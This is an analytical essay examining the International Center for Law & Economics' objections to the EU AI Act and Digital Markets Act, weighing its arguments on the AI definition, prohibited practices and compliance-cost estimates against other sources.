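# The International Center for Law &amp; Economics' critique of the EU AI Act

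## ICLE, the EU AI Act and the Digital Markets Act

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) is a think tank in Portland, Oregon, that applies economic analysis to law, especially competition law and technology regulation. It generally prefers markets, and case-by-case decisions by courts or agencies, to ex ante regulation, which applies in advance and without proof of harm in the particular case. ICLE has criticised two large ex ante laws that the European Union recently passed. The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024, regulates artificial intelligence across the whole economy. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), from 2022, imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms. ICLE first objected that the AI Act defined AI too broadly, and later that the law's costs deter innovation and protect dominant companies.

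### ICLE's method and funding

Geoffrey Manne founded ICLE in 2009 and has been its president since 2018, according to his ICLE staff profile. He had earlier taught law and worked in Microsoft's legal department, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups.

The method is older than ICLE. In 1984 the American legal scholar Frank Easterbrook argued that the law should minimise the total harm from two kinds of mistake: condemning conduct that helps consumers (a false positive) and allowing conduct that is harmful. He thought false positives usually do more harm, because competition wears down a monopoly that a court wrongly tolerates, while a wrong precedent stays in place. Auer, Hurwitz and colleagues (2018) brought this reasoning to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *FTC Hearings on Competition & Consumer Protection in the 21st Century*. They added the economist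 Harold Demsetz's warning against the "nirvana fallacy" of comparing a real market with an ideal one instead of with what a regulator could achieve. They asked for "detailed, case-by-case assessments" and no presumption that, say, network effects harm competition. This conclusion depends heavily on Easterbrook's empirical premise that competition wears down monopolies. If a dominant platform can hold its position for decades, wrongly tolerating it does more harm, and the same reasoning favours earlier intervention.

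ICLE has applied this method to AI. In *JFTC Request for Information and Comments Concerning Generative AI and Competition*, Manne, Auer and colleagues (2024) told Japan's competition authority that stopping large technology companies from competing in AI could cause the harms officials want to avoid. Dirk Auer directs ICLE's competition work and teaches European competition law at Liège. Their co-authors included Kristian Stout, ICLE's director of innovation policy, and Lazar Radic, a senior scholar of competition policy. Mikołaj Barczentewicz, a senior scholar at ICLE and an associate professor of law at the University of Surrey, was the main early author on the AI Act. When ICLE (2022) announced his brief, it warned that the draft's definitions could make the Act a law governing all software.

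ICLE does not disclose its donors. In a footnote about its independence in the 2018 submission, it says its money comes from many companies, organisations and individuals, "including firms with interests both supportive of and in opposition to" its ideas. It also says that this support is unrestricted unless it notes otherwise, and that the views are the authors' own.

ProPublica's *International Policy Network*, a database entry for tax filings under ICLE's legal name, records revenue of $7.37 million in 2024, up from $2.25 million in 2019. Contributions made up about 96% of the 2024 total. InfluenceWatch traced $592,000 from the Charles Koch Institute in 2021. For 2022 it found $125,000 from the Sarah Scaife Foundation and $100,000 from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta. Those gifts amount to roughly 12% of ICLE's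 revenue in 2021 and under 5% in 2022, so the donors of most of the money are not publicly identified.

Critics have looked for funding from Google. The Tech Transparency Project, a campaign group, lists an antitrust paper defending Google, by Manne and the law professor Joshua Wright, among studies by academics with Google funding. Google called the group's analysis "highly misleading", Fortune (2017) reported. Oracle, then in a lawsuit with Google, confirmed to Fortune (2016) that it had contributed to the group. Mikołaj Barczentewicz discloses in his Lawfare author note that he has consulted for companies with an interest in the DMA, and ICLE (2025) offered outside researchers grants, typically of $10,000 to $50,000, for work on topics that include that law. Funding from interested parties is a good reason to check any figure that comes only from ICLE, though it doesn't make an argument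 false.

### The case for waiting

ICLE makes its general case against early AI regulation in a filing about American law. In 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked which federal rules hold back AI, and ICLE proposed a policy of "strategic forbearance". Under this policy, a government should intervene only to correct a demonstrated market failure, with a tool that fits the failure, and only when the benefits exceed the costs. ICLE argues that AI-specific rules are poorly suited to this test because AI is a general-purpose technology, like electric power, whose uses nobody can yet foresee. It concludes that such rules will tend to forbid useful things and miss harmful ones.

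ICLE argues that existing law already covers most of the harm, since statutes on fraud, discrimination and product safety apply whatever technology the offender used. The FTC finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it could do a lawyer's work. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission reached a $365,000 settlement with iTutorGroup over recruiting software that automatically rejected older applicants. These cases show that existing law applies to AI, but enforcement came late and depended partly on luck. iTutorGroup's filter came to light because one applicant applied twice with different birth dates, which most people rejected by software never do, and got an interview only as the younger person.

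The more original part of the argument is about option value, the value of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Suppose a rule would cost firms €100 million, which they could not recover if the government later repealed it. The technology has an even chance of being dangerous, in which case the rule would prevent €240 million of harm; otherwise it is harmless. Regulating today has an average net benefit of €20 million (half of 240, minus 100), so the rule passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But suppose a year of use would reveal whether the technology was dangerous, and a dangerous technology would do €40 million of its damage in that year. A government that waited would impose the rule only if the technology proved dangerous, and the rule would then prevent the remaining €200 million of harm. Waiting therefore has an average net benefit of €50 million (half of the difference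 between 200 and 100), which is €30 million more than regulating today.

If $p$ is the chance of danger, $C$ the unrecoverable cost of the rule and $h$ the harm that a dangerous technology does during the delay, waiting is better whenever

$$(1-p)\,C > p\,h.$$

The left side is the expected saving on a rule that proves needless, and the right side is the expected damage in the meantime. The main reply to ICLE is that this damage may be large. If the first year's harm in the example rises from €40 million to €120 million, waiting is worth only €10 million, less than acting at once. When the harm is severe or irreversible, $h$ may be very large, and a better rule next year does not help the people already hurt. Option value can also be a reason to regulate. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher used it in 1974 to argue for caution about developing wilderness, because development such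 as flooding a valley cannot be undone.

The example also assumes that the year of waiting produces the evidence. ICLE describes forbearance as an active strategy for gathering information, and recommends pilot programmes, waivers, monitoring of real deployments, and expiry dates for any AI rules that governments adopt. Yet firms don't always volunteer bad news, and a duty to keep records or report incidents is itself a form of regulation. Some rules produce information, and a rule with an expiry date keeps part of the option open, so governments have more choices than regulating now or regulating later.

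ICLE cites the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 as a precedent for regulatory restraint. By ICLE's account, the law barred safety regulation of US commercial human spaceflight until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred, but required operators to warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their informed consent. The Federal Aviation Administration kept its power to license launches and protect the public on the ground. ICLE credits this restraint with helping to build an industry that now has reusable rockets, private space stations and lunar landers.

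The precedent is weaker than it looks. The 2004 law set an eight-year moratorium, which Congress has repeatedly extended and which now runs to January 2028. This suggests that a policy of waiting for data can be hard to end. The moratorium also covered only the safety of the people on board, so it cannot account for much of the progress in rockets that carry satellites. The most serious problem with the comparison is that space tourists choose the risk and consent to it in writing, while job applicants do not consent to screening software in any comparable way and often do not know it is being used.

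ICLE also cites an estimate by the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, another think tank, that a patchwork of state privacy laws would cost American firms more than $1 trillion over ten years. Because that figure measures the cost of many conflicting laws, and the AI Act is a single regulation for the whole EU, it is little evidence of what regulating early would cost.

### What the AI Act requires

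The AI Act sorts uses of AI into four tiers by their potential harm and sets duties before the harm occurs. The top tier covers prohibited practices, such as social scoring that leads to unjustified bad treatment of people. The second covers high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation and logs, and design for human oversight. Before selling the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets these requirements. The third tier imposes transparency duties, such as requiring a chatbot's provider to make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as a spam filter, falls in the lowest tier and gets no new product requirements.

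For most uses on the high-risk list, including hiring, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. ICLE worries that the Act demands too much of companies, but scholars of fundamental rights have the opposite concern. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, argues that the law may protect rights far less than it promises, because it leaves critical regulatory tasks largely to AI providers without adequate oversight.

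The Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter with two levels of duties. Every provider must document the model, give information to the developers who build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models pose systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also run evaluations, including adversarial tests, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack.

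The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic calculations such as additions and multiplications. Ten thousand chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in under twelve days. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk or change the threshold. ICLE objects to parts of this scheme, though a threshold has the advantage of sparing most small developers the heavier duties.

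The maximum fine depends on the breach. It is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a prohibited practice, €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for misleading the authorities. Providers of general-purpose models face the €15 million or 3% cap. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €700,000 for a prohibited practice, while a company with a turnover of €100 billion risks up to €7 billion.

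The AI Act's rules take effect in stages, and the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that the law firm Cooley dates to July 2026, postponed some of them. The dates below for high-risk systems come from Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and the December 2026 dates come from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
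| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes; the Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions; marking of synthetic content by generative systems that were on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, as in hiring or education |
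| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside regulated products |

As of December 2026, the Act's high-risk duties, its most detailed requirements for product makers, do not yet apply, so any figure for their cost is still a forecast.

### The Digital Markets Act

The DMA regulates companies by size and position. It covers listed types of service, called core platform services, which include search engines, app stores, social networks and operating systems. The Commission presumes that a company is a gatekeeper if it has had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last year, and offers the same core platform service in at least three member states. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A company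 can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can, after a market investigation, designate a company that does not meet these thresholds. The Commission designated the first gatekeepers, Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, in September 2023. A gatekeeper may not favour its own products over rivals' in rankings, or combine personal data across its services without consent. It must let users install rival app stores and take their data elsewhere. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. ICLE disagrees most with how the DMA handles proof. In an ordinary competition case, a company can argue that a practice helps consumers, and the authority has to weigh that argument, but the DMA gives gatekeepers no such general defence.

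## 2021 to 2024: objections to the Act's definition of AI and its bans

The AI Act's duties for AI systems apply only to software that meets its definition of an AI system, so a loose definition could extend those duties to software in general. Barczentewicz made this complaint in a December 2021 paper with Benjamin Mueller, an analyst at the Center for Data Innovation. The paper was published by the Center, which is part of the Information Technology & Innovation Foundation, rather than by ICLE. In March 2022 Barczentewicz repeated the complaint in an ICLE brief that also criticized two of the Act's bans.

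### How a spreadsheet could become high-risk AI

Under Article 3(1) of the Commission's April 2021 draft, software counted as AI if its developer had used a technique listed in Annex I and it could generate outputs, such as predictions or decisions, for objectives that people had set. Barczentewicz and Mueller pointed out in *More Than Meets The AI* (2021) that the second condition excludes almost nothing, because nearly all software produces some output for a human purpose. The definition's scope therefore depended on Annex I, which was very broad. It covered machine learning, statistical approaches, search and optimisation methods, and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", including expert systems, which are programs that apply rules taken from human experts.

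Barczentewicz and Mueller's clearest example is a school that uses a Microsoft Excel macro to help with admissions. The macro compares an applicant's postcode in one column of a spreadsheet with another column and reports whether the applicant lives in the school's catchment area. They count this as a simple logic-based expert system, which satisfies Annex I. The macro also produces an output for a purpose the school chose, which satisfies the rest of Article 3(1). Annex III, the draft's list of high-risk uses, included systems meant to determine access to education, so the macro would also be high-risk. Before using it, the school would have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems, including a conformity assessment.

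The first step is the weakest, because a court might have decided that an expert system must do more than look something up in a table. But the draft did not include that requirement, and a school could not have been sure in advance how a court would rule.

Some of the paper's other examples fail because it treats whole sectors as high-risk, whereas Annex III listed particular uses within them. One is a bank's tool that helps call-centre staff find a customer's case files. The draft's entry on financial services covered systems that assess creditworthiness, which this tool does not do. Another is a chatbot that directs citizens to the right part of a government website but does not decide who receives a benefit. A recruitment website that warns applicants when they lack a required licence is a better example, because the draft listed recruitment broadly. The draft probably defined a great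 deal of ordinary software as AI, but it would have imposed the heavy duties on much less of it than the paper suggests.

### Narrower definitions and their costs

Barczentewicz and Mueller offered two replacements. The first would limit the Act to machine learning whose outputs humans cannot understand or trace. The second would define AI by what it can do, for instance as a system that can autonomously reach decisions affecting its users' physical welfare. Either would exempt the school's macro, but also some harmful software. A recruiting program that rejects everyone above a certain age, as iTutorGroup's did, follows a rule that anyone can understand, and losing a job opportunity is not a physical harm. Barczentewicz and Mueller reply that lawmakers worried about unfair hiring should regulate hiring, whether or not the employer uses AI.

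They also wanted the definition to cover only systems that learn by themselves and adapt over time. That condition would create a large loophole. Many language models stop learning when their training ends, so the developer of a chatbot could argue that its product was not AI.

Martin Ebers and colleagues, legal scholars in the Robotics and AI Law Society who did not oppose regulation, also criticised the draft definition as too broad in 2021. Other critics thought the draft did too little. Edwards (2022), in *Regulating AI in Europe*, an expert opinion for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, objected that it gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. Anyone with that concern has reason to favour a broad definition, because it stops companies from escaping the law by switching to a simpler technique, and a wrongly rejected job applicant is harmed just as much by a crude formula as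 by a neural network.

The disagreement is partly about how much burden comes with a definition broad enough to avoid missing risky systems. The burden is small if a harmless program that counts as AI carries no further duties, but large if every software developer needs a lawyer to find out how the Act applies to it.

### The adopted definition

EU governments began narrowing the definition before ICLE published its brief in March 2022. In November 2021 the Council, which represents those governments, produced a compromise text that required an AI system to infer how to reach its objectives through "learning, reasoning or modelling". *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text* (Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues, 2022) attributed the revisions to consultation and deliberation among member states and others. ICLE's brief, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, acknowledged that governments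 "seem to have realized this problem". The Council was still pressing for a narrower definition in 2022, according to Grayling's *Policy brief on the state of play of the Artificial Intelligence Act*. The final wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, revised in late 2023. ICLE was therefore right about the draft, but this is not evidence that it caused the change.

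The adopted Article 3(1) has no list of techniques. It covers a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The system does not have to adapt after deployment, which closes the chatbot loophole. Recital 12, part of the preamble that courts use to interpret the law, excludes systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

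This excludes the school's macro from the definition, because a person wrote its rule and the macro only carries it out. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) also exclude standard spreadsheet software, unless it has AI features. Under the final Act, even a system that counts as AI and serves a listed purpose can avoid high-risk status if, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task.

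Older and more complicated techniques are harder to classify. In *Navigating the AI Frontier, Part I*, a post on the near-final text, Barczentewicz and Stout (2024) still called the definition "very broad". They doubted whether recital 12 would exclude expert systems, search algorithms and decision trees, all of which programmers have used for decades. They also suggested that code written with an AI assistant might not qualify for the recital's exclusion, since humans had not "solely" defined its rules. This last argument is weak because the recital concerns how the finished program works, and a program that follows a fixed rule does not infer just because an AI assistant helped write it.

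The Commission's guidelines settle some of these doubts. They exclude a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with a fixed formula, but they count an early expert system for medical diagnosis as AI, even though human specialists supplied its knowledge. Presumably the difference is that the diagnostic system combines many rules to reach a conclusion that nobody wrote down for that patient, unlike a macro that applies a single comparison. But the guidelines don't specify how much combining is enough, and elsewhere they refer to "non-AI medical device expert systems" without explaining how those differ.

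Logistic regression raises a more important problem. It is a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a borrower will default. The guidelines exclude systems that speed up or approximate "well established" methods, such as linear and logistic regression. They also say that many years of use can indicate that a system does only basic data processing. Yet lenders have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and credit scoring is on the Act's high-risk list. Excluding these scores from the definition would leave a common form of credit scoring outside the Act, while including them would show that long use is a poor guide to what counts as AI. The guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice of the EU can give a final answer.

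The Commission's broader reply is that the vast majority of AI systems will have no duties under the Act. In a note published by the legal news site Conventus Law, lawyers at Linklaters found "plenty of grey" in the guidelines but also doubted that it mattered much, because the technology behind the heavily regulated uses will often clearly be AI. This is convincing for a video game or a spam filter, but less so for a lender's regression model, whose use is plainly on the Act's list of heavily regulated uses but whose technique is borderline. Barczentewicz and Stout predicted that developers would have to pay for detailed analysis of whether their systems were covered. Developers of these borderline systems do face that cost, but they are a much smaller group than the whole software industry.

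### Social scoring

Article 5 of the Act bans some practices outright. García Majado (2025), in *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, explains that these practices cannot occur without putting fundamental rights and EU values at risk. Vague wording does more damage in Article 5 than in the high-risk rules, because a company cannot make a banned practice lawful by documenting it well.

The 2021 draft banned social scoring by public authorities or on their behalf. The ban covered systems that rated people over time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics, if the score led to bad treatment that was out of proportion to the behaviour or occurred in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from. The Council's November 2021 text extended the ban to private companies, and the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that the European Parliament's negotiators made the same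 change in February 2023. According to ICLE's announcement of his brief, Barczentewicz warned that the ban could outlaw the risk scores that lenders and insurers already used.

The ban does not apply when a bank refuses a loan because the applicant failed to repay earlier ones. The refusal is based on the applicant's behaviour and is bad for them, but it is proportionate and the data come from the same setting as the decision. If the bank instead refuses because of who the applicant's friends are on a social network, the ban could apply, because those data come from an unrelated setting. Barczentewicz's objection is strongest in cases like this, where a score may be illegal because of where its data came from, even if it predicts default accurately.

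The adopted text keeps both conditions, and either is enough to trigger the ban. Under the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, credit scoring and risk assessment for health and life insurance normally count as high-risk, and become illegal only if they also meet the ban's conditions. The law sets detailed requirements for credit scoring, which would make little sense if it banned all credit scoring. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that, in the Commission's view, a lender may score borrowers on relevant financial data if the treatment is justified and proportionate and the score does not rely on unrelated social data.

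The worry still applies in a narrower form. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the Commission's guidelines give an example of social scoring in which an insurer obtains a customer's spending data from a bank and uses them in decisions about life insurance, although the data have nothing to do with eligibility.

Whether that is a defect depends on the ban's purpose. Genicot's *Scoring the European citizen in the AI era* notes that China's Social Credit System inspired the ban, but that public and private bodies in Europe score people too. He regards the flexible wording as an advantage because it lets the ban restrain disproportionate scoring in Europe. Barczentewicz and Genicot therefore agree that the ban can reach existing European practices. An insurer with more data may be able to charge low-risk customers less. But customers can't easily find out that their shopping has raised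 their premium, or contest the increase, and this is a good reason to restrict the data even if pricing becomes somewhat less accurate.

### Subliminal techniques

The draft also banned AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes physical or psychological harm. Barczentewicz and Mueller complained that these terms were new to EU law and undefined. They argued that because all marketing tries to change behaviour, judges might extend the ban to ordinary advertising, recommendation systems or user interface design. In his brief for ICLE, Barczentewicz added that "the drafters may be conflating science and science fiction".

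The claim about novelty is partly wrong. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* points out that EU audiovisual law already prohibits subliminal techniques in advertising. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices also defines materially distorting a consumer's behaviour as appreciably impairing the consumer's ability to make an informed decision. The argument about advertising leaves out the draft's other conditions, since viewers are conscious of an ordinary shoe advert and it rarely injures anyone.

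Barczentewicz's argument about the science was stronger. Much of the popular fear dates to 1957, when the market researcher James Vicary said that flashing messages during a film had raised a cinema's sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola. He later admitted that he had too little data. Laboratory studies have found only modest effects. In 2006 the psychologist Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a soft drink too briefly for people to notice. This made participants more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. That effect falls far short of physical or psychological harm.

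Other critics drew the opposite lesson from the same weakness, that the rules should protect people better. Much online manipulation, such as a false countdown that hurries a buyer, is visible, so a ban on subliminal techniques alone would miss it. *Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, criticised later amendments on manipulation as vague and lacking scientific support. The amendments mentioned "personality traits" six times without defining the term. The article called for precise definitions drawn from psychology and AI.

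In the adopted version, legislators widened the ban to cover "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as the law firm Wiggin notes, and to include financial harm. But they also required that the harm be significant and that the technique appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision, which is close to the wording of the 2005 directive. These conditions largely address the fear about ordinary advertising. The Commission also says that the bans should be read narrowly because the fines are so high, and that they don't cover lawful persuasion.

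The guidelines only partly resolve the complaint about vagueness. The Act still does not define subliminal techniques, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, and its preamble extends the term to techniques that people know about but cannot resist. The guidelines give the example of images or text flashed too quickly for the conscious mind to register. Their example of lawful persuasion is personalised recommendations that use transparent algorithms and give users control. A video feed with an opaque algorithm, built to keep people watching, fits neither example. Sousa e Silva (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Act*, still called the forbidden practices "ill-defined".

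Legislators still had trouble with definitions when they added to the list of bans. In April 2026, negotiators had a preliminary agreement on bans covering AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate content or child sexual abuse material, according to a note by the Council of the EU (2026). The harm was clear, unlike the harm from subliminal messages, but negotiators had not yet agreed how the preamble should define intimate parts.

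### ICLE's statement on adoption

The European Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU AI Act* (2024). ICLE's statement (2024) refers to "today's vote" but is dated 11 March. It quotes Barczentewicz as saying that it was difficult to tell whether the Act would have much effect, good or bad, because so much depended on rules that officials had yet to write. He saw some hope that the whole framework would turn out friendlier to innovation than the text suggested. A month earlier, he and Stout had warned that uncertainty about the Act's definition of AI threatened "to cast a shadow over the entire software industry".

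Barczentewicz now saw privacy and copyright law, rather than the Act, as the main obstacles for EU developers. He feared that "myopic enforcers" would apply those laws disproportionately, without treating technological and economic growth as serious values. In his view, legislators had falsely claimed that existing law was clear enough, and so gave up the chance to settle these problems.

Privacy law had already disrupted AI services by then. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about a month. But OpenAI is an American company, and EU privacy law also binds foreign firms that serve people in the EU. The episode shows that privacy enforcement can hold back AI in Europe, but not that it puts European developers at a disadvantage to foreign ones. If Barczentewicz was right about the main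 obstacles, a narrower AI Act would do little for European developers unless legislators also changed the other laws.

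## 2025: compliance costs, innovation and incumbents

Every year the US Trade Representative, who runs American trade negotiations, invites comments for a report on foreign trade barriers. In November 2025 ICLE (2025) published comments asking the office to list the AI Act, the DMA and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in the report. ICLE estimated that the AI Act probably harms US exports by more than $500 million a year, the highest category on the Trade Representative's scale. In March 2024 Barczentewicz had found it difficult to tell whether the Act would have much effect. ICLE opposed retaliatory tariffs and recommended negotiation.

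ICLE's main objections are that the Act's fixed compliance costs keep small firms out of the market, that its vague terms deter investment, and that the Act covers services that companies provide from outside the EU.

### How a fixed cost protects large companies

A fixed compliance cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. ICLE puts the cost for a small firm at up to €400,000 per high-risk system. That is 40% of revenue for a start-up with €1 million of revenue in the EU, but 0.04% for a company with €1 billion. If both normally keep 10% of revenue as profit, the start-up goes from a profit of €100,000 to a loss of €300,000, while the large company's profit falls from €100 million to €99.6 million. The start-up may then stay out of the EU, leaving the large company with one fewer competitor.

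Most of the €400,000 is a one-off expense. The study behind the figure estimates yearly upkeep at €71,400.

| Revenue in the EU | €400,000 in the first year | €71,400 in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 40% | 7.1% |
| €10 million | 4% | 0.7% |
| €1 billion | 0.04% | 0.007% |

Even the upkeep would take most of the start-up's €100,000 profit. A large company usually sells more than one high-risk system, so it pays more than the table shows, but it would need a thousand such systems to reach the start-up's 40%. ICLE is therefore right that the cost is a heavier burden for small firms. How much heavier depends on how realistic the €400,000 figure is and how many firms have to pay it.

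### The €400,000 and the research budgets

ICLE's footnote for the €400,000 figure cites Mueller's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), a report for the Center for Data Innovation. Mueller took his numbers from the European Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which the think tank CEPS wrote with two consultancies. They estimated that a company would spend €193,000 to €330,050 to set up a quality management system (documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring products) and take one product through a conformity assessment.

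*Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the study team's reply published by CEPS, says that Mueller had probably just added the top of that range to the €71,400 of upkeep. It points out that only a company with no quality management system would pay the full amount. A Commission official told the news site Tech Monitor that the estimate came from an expert on medical devices who was thinking of companies with 100 employees, whereas Mueller had applied it to firms with up to 50.

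Mueller answered that if established companies already have quality management systems, the cost falls on newcomers. This is a good reply. The CEPS correction lowers the estimate of the Act's average cost, but it supports the claim that the Act favours incumbents, since a young software company is the kind of firm that has no such system.

The €400,000 figure is a plausible worst case, as other estimates are somewhat lower. *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a 2026 study of German start-ups by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, reports that the Commission's study put the first-year total for one product at €216,000 to €319,000 for a company with 50 employees. In Liebl and Klein's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), half of the 63 start-ups that estimated their own costs expected to pay between €160,000 and €330,000.

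Mueller's report also estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years, a much weaker figure that ICLE left out. The CEPS authors explained that he had applied a 17% compliance cost to all investment in AI, although their study assumed that only 10% of AI systems would be high-risk. Haataja and Bryson (2021) added in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?* that he had failed to separate the Commission's own impact assessment from the study that supported it.

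ICLE also writes that compliance could take 15-20% of small firms' research budgets. It cites a May 2025 article by Gideon Abako in the online magazine *AI Policy Bulletin*, but does not say which firms the percentage describes or how it was calculated. For comparison, *The AI Act* (2022), a paper on small firms by the consultancy Intellera, uses a model company with 150 employees that spends €3.4 million a year on research and development. A €400,000 bill would take about 12% of that budget in the first year, and upkeep would take about 2% in later years. ICLE's percentage is plausible for a smaller company's first year, but not as a permanent burden.

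### How many systems are high-risk

The Commission expected 5-15% of AI applications to be high-risk. ICLE writes that "recent surveys of AI developers" suggest the actual figure is 33-50%, and concludes that the Commission massively underestimated the Act's reach. ICLE's footnote cites only one survey, by Liebl and Klein, from late 2022. They asked 113 start-ups in six countries to classify their own main product under a draft of the Act, and about a third of the start-ups had not studied the Act beforehand. The survey also predates the adopted text's exemptions for some systems on the high-risk list.

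The appliedAI Institute's 2026 study provides better evidence. Its researchers used a language model and legal reviewers to classify German AI start-ups under the adopted Act. They were able to classify 559 of the 628 start-ups, and 142 of those (25.4%) had a high-risk product. That share is still well above the Commission's range, but it would have been lower if the researchers had applied the exemptions.

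The two figures also measure different things. The appliedAI researchers counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its products was high-risk, and the average start-up in their data had about four products. If 100 start-ups have four products each and 25 of them have one high-risk product, 25% of the start-ups are high-risk but only about 6% of the products are, which is within the Commission's range. The share of start-ups matters more for the entrenchment argument, because a small company with one high-risk product has to set up the whole quality management system. The Commission probably underestimated how many start-ups the high-risk duties would affect, but ICLE's range is out of date and too high.

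### Legal uncertainty and reach beyond the EU

ICLE argues that companies cannot be sure which systems are high-risk, because the list is broad and the Commission can amend it. The appliedAI researchers' difficulties support this. They write that software that plans work shifts may be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers, but could easily become high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics. In September 2026 the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) still found that many of the most important issues for AI providers were unclear.

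ICLE reads the data rules less fairly. It quotes the requirement that training data be free of errors "to the best extent possible", then criticises the Act for aiming to eliminate bias completely. The Act requires only appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias.

The Act also covers providers and users of AI outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. ICLE gives the example of a Chicago consulting firm that uses AI to develop a strategy for a European client. The Act does cover that firm but would require almost nothing of it, because strategy advice is not on the high-risk list. The rule matters more for a Texas company that ranks job applicants for an employer in Paris. Without the rule, the employer could avoid the law by sending the applications abroad. ICLE wants the Act to cover only systems specifically targeted at the EU market, which would exempt the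 consulting firm but might also exempt a ranking service that sells worldwide.

The Act's wide reach weakens ICLE's argument that it will discourage American companies from building AI facilities in Europe. ICLE reasons that a company doing the same research in the United States or Japan faces no comparable burden, and calculates that a yearly cost of $15.2 million, at a discount rate of 10%, is equivalent to paying $152 million today. This cost is a reason to avoid selling in the EU, but it gives companies little reason to move their research elsewhere, because a company that sells a high-risk system in the EU has the same duties wherever it built the system, and the Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market.

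### The $500 million total and the delayed launches

ICLE builds its total from three parts. The largest is the direct compliance cost of "at least 30 major U.S. technology companies", which ICLE estimates at more than $450 million a year. The second is revenue lost when Apple, Google and Meta delayed AI products in Europe, which it estimates at hundreds of millions of dollars. The third is an unspecified amount for lost sales, investment and innovation.

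ICLE gives no source for the number of companies or for the losses from delays. The first part appears to be 30 times $15.2 million, or $456 million. The $15.2 million is an average for large digital companies from a July 2025 study by the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), the trade body that gave ICLE money in 2022.

ICLE's multiplication of the $15.2 million figure is doubtful. When CCIA (2025) previewed the study, it said that all EU digital rules cost a large US company an average of $430 million a year, and cost the five largest $2.2 billion together. If the $15.2 million is also an average for those five, their combined cost under the AI Act is $76 million, and ICLE's total assumes that 25 smaller companies would each pay as much as one of the five largest. The AI Act is also a minor expense by CCIA's estimates. CCIA's *New Study Finds EU Digital Regulations Cost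 U.S. Companies* (2025) attributes roughly $1 billion of the $2.2 billion to the DMA, and $76 million would be about 3% of that $2.2 billion.

Even $456 million is below the $500 million threshold, so ICLE's total depends on the delayed launches. Those delays had other causes:

- Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, because of the DMA's requirements to open its systems to other companies.
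- Google postponed the European launch of Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, in June 2023. Ireland's data protection authority had said that Google had not given it enough information about privacy.
- Meta held back its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024 after the same authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' public posts.

All three products had reached EU users by the spring of 2025, before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply that August. ICLE's three examples are evidence about the DMA and the GDPR, though companies may have held back other features partly because of the AI Act. Without the three examples, ICLE's documented costs are between $76 million and $456 million a year, and most of that is still a forecast.

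### What the GDPR studies suggest

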